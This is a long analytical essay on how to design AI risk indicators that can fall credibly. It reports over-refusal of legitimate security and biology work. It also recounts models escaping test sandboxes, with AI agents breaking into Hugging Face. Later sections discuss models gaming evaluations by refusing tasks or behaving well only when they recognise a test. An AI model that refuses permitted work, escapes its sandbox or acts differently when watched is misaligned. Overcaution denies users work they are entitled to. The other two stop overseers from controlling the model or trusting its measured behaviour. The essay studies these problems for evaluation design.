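On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with one for compressing two years of AI progress into a single year. A later model could therefore do all of a junior researcher's work without crossing the new threshold. The change came when Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old one.

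In April, after readers pointed out that the new threshold could mean either doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. If progress depended equally on researchers' work and on computing power, doubling researchers' output alone would speed progress up by only about 41 percent (the square root of 2 is 1.41). Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy, which is fair if the threshold had always meant overall progress. But anyone who had read it the other way would have to discard their earlier comparison.

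Anthropic's May change to the threshold for new kinds of weapons did make earlier and later assessments incomparable, because its models might have met the old threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

Moving from tiers to written arguments creates a different problem, because two arguments written a year apart have no common scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Readers learn far more from a good safety case than from a tier, including which part of the risk has changed. But a company could have much better evidence in its second argument than in its first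 and reach the same conclusion, that the risk is acceptable.

### One Chinese model and three baselines

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish the model's weights within two weeks. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

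| Model | Tasks solved | K3.1 Pro (81%) compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |

Each comparison measures something different. The first compares two versions of the same model and shows that the cuts worked, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. The second shows that Moonshot's newest model is much better at hacking than its last one. The score would have risen by 57.2 points without the cuts, which removed only about a sixth of that increase. The third suggests that, at least on this test, the release added little to what attackers could already do with open models.

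A gauge could therefore have fallen, risen or stayed flat on the same day. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the new model's "cyber-offensive capabilities". That is accurate, but someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that the new model was less dangerous than the old one. The old one was already strong. In US government tests published by NIST, the standards agency, Kimi K3 beat the open-weight model that had been the best at hacking in June 2026.

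The rise from 33.3 to 81 percent matters most to a user deciding whether to install security updates, while the 9.5-point drop matters most to a developer deciding whether to filter its training data. The third baseline can be the most misleading over time because it moves. If every developer compares its new model with the best one already available, each can report almost no added risk while the models as a group become steadily more dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem in biology by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021.

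### Counts, rates and rankings

A running total of AI incidents can never fall, however safe AI becomes. An annual count can fall, but it also depends on how much people use AI and how much companies disclose.

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. In *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, it classes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as a hazard, while noting that no harm had occurred. If Anthropic had kept its assessment secret, the monitor would have had one fewer entry. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) covers a model that reached the internet through a configuration flaw during a test, again without direct harm. Both events deserve attention, but using the number of entries as a risk gauge would penalise companies and testers for being open.

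Rates can show an improvement that counts hide. Suppose AI causes 100 incidents in a year when people give it a billion tasks, and 150 the next year, when they give it three billion. The running total rises from 100 to 250 and the annual count rises by half, but the rate per task falls by half.

The choice of denominator can also make AI look safer than it is. In this example, the rate of harm per task halved, but more people were harmed in the second year. If the extra two billion tasks were harmless ones, such as drafting emails, the rate would have fallen without any dangerous task becoming safer. And if each user gave AI ten times as many tasks as before, the rate per user would be five times higher.

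When incidents are rare, even a well-chosen rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts found four serious break-ins, or one per 120 million. If the true rate halved, a second search of the same size would find two on average. But a search would find two or fewer about 24 percent of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

In rankings such as the World Economic Forum's, AI can fall a place only if another risk overtakes it. If every risk on the list halved or doubled in severity, the ranks would stay the same.

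### When threats become rarer

People can also change the scale without noticing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Students who kept seeing the same mix did not change how they judged the dots.

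The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they paid them for consistency. It also appeared with more complex judgements. In one experiment, people judged which of 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see milder ones as threatening. In another, people reviewed 240 research proposals and became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous ones after clearly unethical ones had become rare.

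If experts who rate AI risk do the same, they could keep a gauge high even as the problems they rate become less serious. Levari and colleagues suggest that this tendency may be one reason people who reduce a social problem fail to see their success. Widening a concept is sometimes reasonable. An aviation regulator that has nearly eliminated crashes has good reason to start investigating near misses, but it would be wrong to count them as crashes and conclude that flying is as dangerous as ever.

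Other research has found the opposite effect. In laboratory searches, people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to say they have found one. Targets are also rare in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, appearing in well under 1 percent of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference between the two effects to feedback. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report a target, while those who got no feedback widened their idea of what counted as one, as in the 2018 experiments. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a later study of experts and novices looking for cancerous cells, describes both effects as reliable.

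Like the people who widened their concepts, people who rate AI risk get little feedback. But they judge only a few cases a year, usually against written definitions, and can discuss each one for weeks. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect occurs under those conditions.

The experiments also don't explain the recent rises well, because serious AI incidents became more common in 2026. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common in the fifth experiment, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. If AI assessors react the same way, they may now dismiss events that would have alarmed them two years ago, and their gauges will have risen too little.

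## What does a gauge that never falls cost?

People learn little from a gauge they always expect to get worse, and they may stop responding to it. Safeguards tied to the gauge can also stay in place after they have stopped being useful. Researchers have measured some of these harms, but mostly for tornado warnings and air-raid alerts. Lowering a gauge too early also does harm, and that harm could be far greater.

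### How much people can learn from a reading

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures what people learn from a message by how uncertain they were before it arrived. If the levels of a gauge have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in a reading is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) bits.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

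| How a publisher uses a five-level scale | Average information per reading |
|---|---|
| All five levels equally often | 2.32 bits |
| Two levels equally often | 1 bit |
| One level 90% of the time, another 10% | 0.47 bits |
| Always the same level | 0 bits |

The American colour-coded terrorism alert came close to the bottom row in its last years, when the national level never left yellow.

These figures are upper limits, because a gauge can vary without tracking the danger. If a publisher picked one of the five levels at random each year, each reading would carry 2.32 bits but no information about AI. A gauge that carries little information on average can still be very useful, like a smoke alarm that is silent almost every night. If readers thought the next move of the AI Safety Clock had a 1-in-20 chance of being backward, they would get only 0.07 bits from a forward move but 4.3 bits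 from a backward one. If they were certain it would be forward, they could learn only from its size and timing.

A gauge that can't fall can also hide a rise. Suppose the danger drops from 8 points to 4 and then climbs to 7. The gauge would show 8 throughout, so readers would miss both the improvement and the 75 percent increase that followed.

Nobody seems to have measured how much people learn from AI risk gauges, so for AI this cost is only inferred.

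### Do people stop responding to warnings?

Researchers call it the "cry-wolf effect" when people ignore a real alarm after hearing too many false ones. American tornado warnings are a good test of this effect, because about three in four are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Holding constant other factors, including tornado strength and the length of advance warning, they found 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. But areas with many false alarms could still differ in ways the study didn't measure.

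LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, could rule out such differences because they ran a laboratory experiment. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer aid, then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Different groups received advice with different false alarm rates. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

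InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and that the researchers called the cry-wolf effect significant but moderate.

The strongest evidence against the effect comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which compared survey answers from 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with five years of warning records for their counties. On average, about 87 percent of the warnings in these counties had been false alarms. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken shelter or other precautions. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take precautions.

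The respondents reported their own behaviour, and such reports may be less reliable than a count of deaths. But the survey raises a problem for the cry-wolf explanation of the tornado deaths, since people can hardly lose trust because of a false-alarm ratio they haven't noticed. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 people in which, puzzlingly, a county's actual ratio predicted whether residents took protective action but not what they believed the ratio to be.

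These studies suggest that false alarms can weaken people's response, but that the effect is modest and doesn't appear everywhere. They also give little support for issuing fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* explains that forecasters adopted a higher threshold for warnings, which made them more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents less time. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. But he and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties about equally, so the weather service could not save lives just by improving one at the expense of the other.

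Unlike a tornado warning, which can be checked within hours, the AI Safety Clock never turns out to be right or wrong, so its readers are more likely to get used to its warning than to find it wrong.

Air-raid alerts in Ukraine are a closer comparison, because people there became less responsive even though the danger was real. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak studied more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone app in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) reports that public response and government communications prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the war's first few months, but that the alerts became less effective over time.

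A study of evacuation texts summarised by The Living Library found a similar decline within a single emergency. Phone connectivity in the area dropped by 80 percent within an hour and a half of the first alerts, and later messages had less effect. Some of that decline came from people having already left, rather than from fatigue.

### Fear without a remedy

Readers of an AI risk gauge usually can't do much about the danger. People can take shelter when they get a tornado warning, but an ordinary reader has no equivalent response to IMD's clock. Psychologists have long suspected that a frightening message with no remedy makes people feel resigned or avoid the subject.

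The closest recent evidence again comes from Ukraine. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which 2,006 Ukrainians rated evacuation messages as much more effective when they included a clear plan. Changing how the messages framed the danger made little difference. The paper concludes that people in a war already understand the danger and need to know how to escape it. But the experiment measured what people thought of the messages, not whether anyone left, and it didn't test for fatalism directly.

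*Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, an interview study from Britain during Covid-19, lists helplessness and "alert fatigue" among the reasons people gave for breaking the rules. Participants blamed their fatigue on frequent announcements and constantly changing rules. A gauge that moved up and down every week might therefore tire people as much as one that never fell.

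Two studies have looked at how people react to messages about AI risk, and neither found resignation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But such an audience is unusually interested in the subject, and agreeing with a statement takes little effort.

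People who already knew more about AI risk changed their estimates less. This fits with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short texts about AI safety, but not by enough to show that the texts caused the change. Neither study followed people through months of repeated warnings. The idea that such warnings about AI cause fatigue or fatalism is still an inference from other fields.

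### Credit for safety work

If safety work can't lower a reading, a company or government gets no credit on the gauge for doing it. It's hard to say whether this discourages anyone. The Future of Life Institute's grades can improve and mostly have, but companies might have made the same changes without them.

There is better evidence that AI companies respond to figures on how often their models refuse harmless requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (*RefusalBench*, 2026) note that leading developers openly compete on these figures, claiming a lower rate with each generation of models. For example, the founder of a software company told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. That same month, Anthropic advertised large cuts in these interruptions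 when it launched its next model.

Companies can also aim for the wrong figure. A low refusal rate is good only if the model still refuses dangerous requests, so Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting risky requests. A company could have cited a high refusal rate as evidence of caution, or a low one as evidence of usefulness, without showing that its model could tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

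OpenAI strengthened GPT-6 Astra's safeguards even though the model's tier went up, which also suggests that companies will do safety work without any reward on the gauge. The EU got no visible credit on IMD's clock for enforcing its AI Act, but there is no evidence that this affected its lawmakers. It is plausible that lost credit weakens the incentive to reduce risk, but nobody has documented this for AI.

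### When safeguards block useful work

The drawbacks of overly broad safeguards are much better documented. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

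In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which the company said reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. If so, most of the blocked questions were ones it later decided to allow. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the 85 percent as a drop in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. If that is right, we can't tell what share of all the blocked questions were harmless. In cybersecurity, the company reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session, but some of that drop came from a looser rule that allowed searches for software flaws, not from a more accurate classifier.

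Professional biologists gained less, because Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Scientists' access also depends heavily on which company's model they use. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons). The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. When a model runs a long chain of laboratory software, one refusal can end the whole job.

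Security workers face similar problems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent.

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a computer) | 43.8% |
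| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Students who said they had permission were refused more often, 21.8 percent compared with 11.6 percent, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The study tested three models from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

The problem has persisted, though. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this is not an argument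 against safety measures on commercial models. But the head of one security firm predicts in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that more defenders will make the same switch. If they do, AI companies will also lose the chance to monitor that work for misuse.

All of these safeguards still served a purpose. Fable 5 could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the break-in at Hugging Face had just shown that AI agents could attack a real company. The figures therefore show the burden of broad safeguards while a danger exists. Keeping the safeguards after the danger had passed would impose the same burden with no benefit, but there doesn't appear to be a documented case of this in AI.

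Companies can also reduce much of the burden on legitimate users without lowering a gauge. Anthropic allowed many more biology questions while keeping Fable 5's tier the same, and it set up programmes that give vetted biologists and security workers looser safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, concludes that a model can refuse more of the dangerous biology questions without refusing more of the ordinary ones.

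A gauge stuck at a high level could also draw attention away from risks that are growing. If a government tracks five AI dangers and all five have been rated "high" for years, the ratings won't help it decide where to send its next ten inspectors. No one seems to have measured this effect.

### The cost of lowering too early

Safeguards on commercial models hampered the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but missing safeguards had contributed to the attack itself. OpenAI (2026) found that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a hacking test. To measure the most they could do, it had trained or configured them to refuse fewer hacking requests and had left off the classifiers it uses in its products. OpenAI had not lowered a tier, and it had a good reason to test the models this way, but it concluded that it needed stronger protections during tests.

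In biology, it can be hard to tell which of the two mistakes a company has made. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic blocked the work but could not tell whether it was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). It may have interrupted five honest research projects or helped prevent an attack. Since an attack could kill many people, blocking all five was probably right even if most of the scientists were honest.

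How much it costs to lower a gauge by mistake depends on how quickly someone notices and restores the protection. Suppose a safeguard costs its users 1 unit a month and prevents 20 units of harm a month if the danger still exists. Keeping it for a year costs 12. Lifting it costs nothing if the danger has gone. If the danger remains, the public suffers 20 units a month for the m months it takes to restore the safeguard, then pays 1 a month for the rest of the year. If q is the chance that the danger remains, lifting the safeguard is cheaper on average when

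q × (20m + 12 − m) < 12, or q < 12/(12 + 19m).

If the company could restore the safeguard within a month, it could reasonably lift it at any q below 39 percent. The limit would be 9.5 percent if restoring it took six months, and about 5 percent if it took eleven. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological-weapons filters for eleven months, which shows that a company can fail to notice a missing safeguard for most of a year.

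The calculation assumes that the harm stops once the safeguard returns. That is reasonable for most cybercrime but not for an engineered pathogen, which could keep spreading. Restoring a safeguard quickly would also not help if someone had already stolen the model weights.

Political attention may also be slow to rebuild, though the evidence for this is weak. British officials raised their threat level again immediately after the London bombings, but the attack had already renewed attention. A government that closed its AI safety institute after a run of good readings would have to hire and train new staff to reopen it, and might not do so until after a disaster.

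A gauge like IMD's clock triggers no action, so lowering it too early is a much smaller mistake than prematurely lowering the tier of a model that could help make biological weapons.

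## How can an indicator be built so that a fall is believed?

Astronomers, conservationists and counter-terrorism officials all publish danger levels that come down. Their rules differ, and each set has a weakness, but an AI risk gauge could borrow from all of them.

### An asteroid that went from level 3 to level 0

The Torino scale rates the danger from an asteroid from 0 to 10, according to how likely it is to hit Earth and how much damage it would do. On 27 December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. By late January they put the chance of it hitting Earth in December 2032 at 1.2 percent, which made it a level 3 (The Watchers, 2025). The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reports that the agency's later estimates peaked at 2.8 percent on 18 February and halved the next day after observations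 by a large telescope in Chile. By 25 February the estimate was 0.001 percent and the asteroid was back at level 0.

The probability rose before it collapsed because new observations narrowed the range of places the asteroid could be while Earth was still within that range. In a simplified picture, the asteroid's possible positions on the key date form a line in space, with each point equally likely. If the line is 1.3 million kilometres long and Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, lies on it, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 500,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 2.6 percent, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. When further observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

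This pattern fits the expected-revision rule. In the example, Earth had about a 38 percent chance of still being on the line after the first cut, and 38 percent of 2.6 is about 1. In the other 62 percent of cases, the probability would have fallen to zero and few people would have heard of the asteroid.

Readers had good reasons to believe the fall. The scale covers one stated danger, an impact with Earth, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put the chance of that at 0.004 percent, close to ESA's estimate. But the scale does not cover the Moon, which NASA still gave a 1.7 percent chance of being hit when the asteroid returned to level 0.

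The comparison with AI is also limited because the danger from 2024 YR4 never changed. Richard Binzel, who developed the scale, told CNN that an asteroid either hits or misses, so any probability in between only measures uncertainty (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*). An AI gauge has to track a danger that does change, in systems that may detect that they are being measured.

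### Five years below the line

The Red List, published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), sorts species by their risk of extinction. Under IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025), assessors move a species to a higher category of threat "without delay", but may move it to a lower one only when it has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years. This is asymmetric revision, but the rule is public, so readers know that a species may have been safer than its category suggests for up to five years. If the original category was a mistake, assessors can correct it immediately after reassessing the species against all the criteria.

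The Mauritius kestrel was down to eight pairs in 1987–88. After a ban on hunting, it recovered to 56–68 pairs by 1994, and IUCN lowered its status from critically endangered to endangered.

Assessors must also give a reason for every change of category. They call a change genuine only if the change in the species' situation was enough by itself to cross the threshold. IUCN illustrates this with two invented species whose estimated populations rise from 150 to 400, crossing the threshold of 250 that moves them from endangered to vulnerable. In one species, the known population grew to 350 and researchers found another 50 animals, so the improvement is genuine. In the other, the known population grew only to 200 and researchers found 200 more. Assessors have to record that change as new information, because the species should have been listed as vulnerable all along.

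Laji.fi's *Reasons for change*, which explains the Finnish Red List, warns that only genuine changes support conclusions about how species are faring. Conservationists keep other changes out of the trend by back-casting, which means recomputing old readings with current knowledge. According to National Red List, a website on such lists, they assume a species has always been in its present category unless they have evidence of a genuine change. The second invented species would therefore count as vulnerable in both assessments, and the trend would show no improvement. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it revised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

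Lowering a species' risk category can also lead people to stop protecting it. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that moved from endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90 percent, and by 2008 it was critically endangered. Conservationists intervened again, and it improved to near threatened in 2024. IUCN's definition of near threatened includes species that would probably become threatened if conservation work stopped, so readers can take the label as a warning that an improvement depends on continued protection.

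### Warnings that expire

When the United States replaced its colour-coded terrorism alert in 2011, the Department of Homeland Security decided to give every new alert an end date because, according to its *NTAS Process* (2011), information about threats usually goes out of date.

No threat met the standard for an alert in the system's first four years. In December 2015 the department added the bulletin, a milder warning for general trends, according to DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System*. On 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran, it published a bulletin about possible retaliation. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) carried its expiry date and time, 11:59 pm on 22 September 2025, on the front page.

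Expiry dates achieve little if a warning is easy to renew. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security extended its general terrorism bulletin by another six months, its third reissue according to the magazine Flying. The acting secretary explained that the country's enemies "remain focused on attacking the United States", a reason that would justify renewing the bulletin indefinitely.

The opposite problem is that readers can't tell what the absence of a warning means. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025), the June 2025 bulletin was the first since the previous one expired in November 2023. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran, and a day later the department had not published a warning. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, noted that the advisory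 website had not been updated since 17 February because of a lapse in government funding. A week later, Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026), in *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats*, reported that the White House had held back a separate bulletin meant for police. An official said the bulletin was badly written and needed a review for accuracy. The public could not tell whether there was no warning because the danger was low, nobody was running the website or politicians were involved.

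### A threat level that ministers don't set

In Britain, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the national threat level independently of ministers and formally reviews it every six months. In February 2021 it lowered the level from "severe" to "substantial", three months after raising it. The home secretary, Priti Patel (2021), explained in *Security Update* that attacks in Europe had lost momentum since the previous autumn. The centre raised the level again after two attacks in Britain, then lowered it three months later, in February 2022, The Independent reported.

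The definitions make this easier because "severe" means that an attack is highly likely and "substantial" that it is likely, so the centre can lower the level without telling anyone they are safe. In Counter Terrorism Policing's *Terrorism threat level lowered to Substantial* (2019), the country's senior counter-terrorism officer welcomed "positive developments" and said in the same sentence that an attack was still likely, so nobody could have accused him of ruling one out if it had followed.

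But outsiders can't check the secret intelligence behind the level, so they have to trust the centre. The level has never gone below "substantial", the third of five steps, since the government began publishing it in 2006. It covers only terrorism, and partly for that reason the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a review of the system in *National security developments and the national threat level* in May 2026, when threats linked to foreign states were growing. If the government added those threats to the existing level, a fall in terrorism might no longer show. A separate level for them would avoid this.

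### Rules for an AI gauge

An AI gauge should measure one quantity, such as how often a company's models take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Other dangers need their own gauges. The Torino scale correctly showed 0 for the asteroid 2024 YR4 despite the danger to the Moon, because its stated scope is limited to Earth.

A company should publish capability and residual risk side by side. If safeguards cut the share of misuse attempts that succeed from 60 percent to 3 percent, readers who see only the lower figure may conclude the model is harmless and the safeguards are unnecessary. People made roughly this mistake with the woylie. Someone also has to check that the safeguards are on wherever people use the model, as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms showed.

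The conditions for lowering the level should be published before the results. The British centre explains its reasons afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the same evidence would have been enough a year earlier. If a company publishes its condition in January and meets it in July, anyone can compare the result with the condition.

Every reading, high or low, should expire unless someone renews it with new evidence. An expired reading shouldn't default to "low". IUCN has a category called Data Deficient for species it knows too little about, and it stresses that this is not a level of threat. An AI gauge could have a similar "not determined" reading. Companies could also use it for precautionary designations, so that readers could distinguish a danger a company has shown from one it can't rule out. IUCN warns that assessors may use the Data Deficient label too readily. An AI company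 would have less reason to overuse "not determined" if models with that reading had to keep their stronger safeguards until someone tested them properly.

Each change to the indicator should come with one of a few standard reasons: the danger changed, new information corrected an earlier reading, or the rules changed. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier similarly thought that terrorism alerts could be useful if people knew what had caused a change, what it meant and what to do about it.

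### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a company's newest model 600 new tasks every quarter. Each task gives the model a chance to do something harmful and unauthorised, such as deleting a stranger's files. The danger level comes down one step if the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful actions stays below 1 percent for two quarters in a row.

With no harmful actions, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.5 percent. With one, the limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing one or none is 5 percent:

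(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ + 600p(1 − p)⁵⁹⁹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.8 percent.

The rule therefore allows at most one harmful action per quarter. Two give a limit of about 1.05 percent, which narrowly fails, and three give about 1.3 percent.

| True rate of harmful actions | Chance of passing one quarter | Chance of passing two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 77% |

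The rule almost never lowers the level for a model that does harm in 1 percent of tasks, but it is also slow to lower it for a model that has improved. A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass two quarters in a row only 4 percent of the time. With 2,400 tasks a quarter, it would do so about 71 percent of the time. A company that complains that the gauge never comes down could therefore pay for more tests instead of asking for an easier threshold.

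The level should go up without delay, but not every time a model fails the test for lowering it. A model with a true rate of 0.2 percent would fail that test about one quarter in three, so its level would keep rising and falling. The evaluator could instead raise the level after four or more harmful actions in a quarter and leave it unchanged after two or three. The level would then rise by mistake in about 3 percent of quarters for a model with a rate of 0.2 percent, and would rise in about 85 percent of quarters for a model with a rate of 1 percent. A serious incident in real use should also raise the level, regardless of the test results.

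The evaluator will eventually have to replace the kind of tasks it uses, perhaps because models have learned to recognise them, and it should then run the old and new panels on the same model. If the model does harm in 2 percent of the old tasks and 4 percent of the new ones, the evaluator can link the two series by dividing new results by two. The 1 percent limit becomes 2 percent on the new panel. If a later model scores 3 percent on the new panel, that equals 1.5 percent on the old scale, an improvement on the first model's 2 percent. Without the link, readers would see a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

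The factor of two is only an estimate. With 600 trials on each panel, it would rest on 12 harmful actions on one and 24 on the other, and the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4. Ten times as many trials would narrow that range to about 1.6 to 2.5. The factor could also differ between models, so the evaluator should check it on several. It has to do this while models still sometimes fail the old panel, because it can't calculate a ratio from zero.

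An AI company that keeps its old models can run them on the new panel and recalculate every earlier reading directly. Conservationists can't go back and recount the kestrels of 1988.

### Could a company game it?

A company could run the panel many times and publish only the best result. A model with a true rate of 1 percent has a 1.7 percent chance of passing once, but about a 16 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The evaluator should therefore announce each test in advance and publish every result. It should also keep the tasks secret until it has used them, so the company can't train the model on them.

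A model could also pass by refusing tasks. If it does harm in 1 percent of the tasks it attempts but refuses 80 percent of them, its rate over all tasks is 0.2 percent. Counting only the tasks it attempts would fix this, provided the evaluator added tasks until the model had attempted 600.

Evaluation awareness is the most serious objection to the design, and nobody has a complete answer to it. Suppose a model does harm in 2 percent of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 95 percent of the time. Its measured rate would be 0.1 percent, and it would have a 77 percent chance of having its level lowered. More trials would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. The evaluator could build some tasks from records of real work and compare the results with what monitoring finds in actual use. If the two disagree, or if telling the model that it is being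 tested changes its behaviour, the reading should be "not determined". For the most capable models, that could be the reading most of the time.

People outside the company can exploit a gauge too. Schneier pointed out that a sensible terrorist would wait for the alert level to drop. Attackers would learn little from a gauge of how often a model misbehaves on its own, but a gauge of misuse might reveal when a company was about to relax its filters. The company could publish the level without saying which filters it had changed.

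Once a level can come down, people will press for it to be lowered. A company would like to save the cost of monitoring, and a government would like to announce a success. Publishing the conditions for lowering it in advance helps, because officials would have to change the rule in public to get the result they wanted. The company should also remove protections one at a time and keep paying for the tests after the level has come down. Without those tests, it wouldn't notice if the danger returned.

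No such rate can measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a model would do something catastrophic once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing it in 600 trials is 0.06 percent. A good result is evidence about catastrophes only to the extent that the same faults cause both minor and major harm. A fall in this gauge might justify less checking of a model's routine work, but not weaker security against theft or weaker filters for biological weapons.

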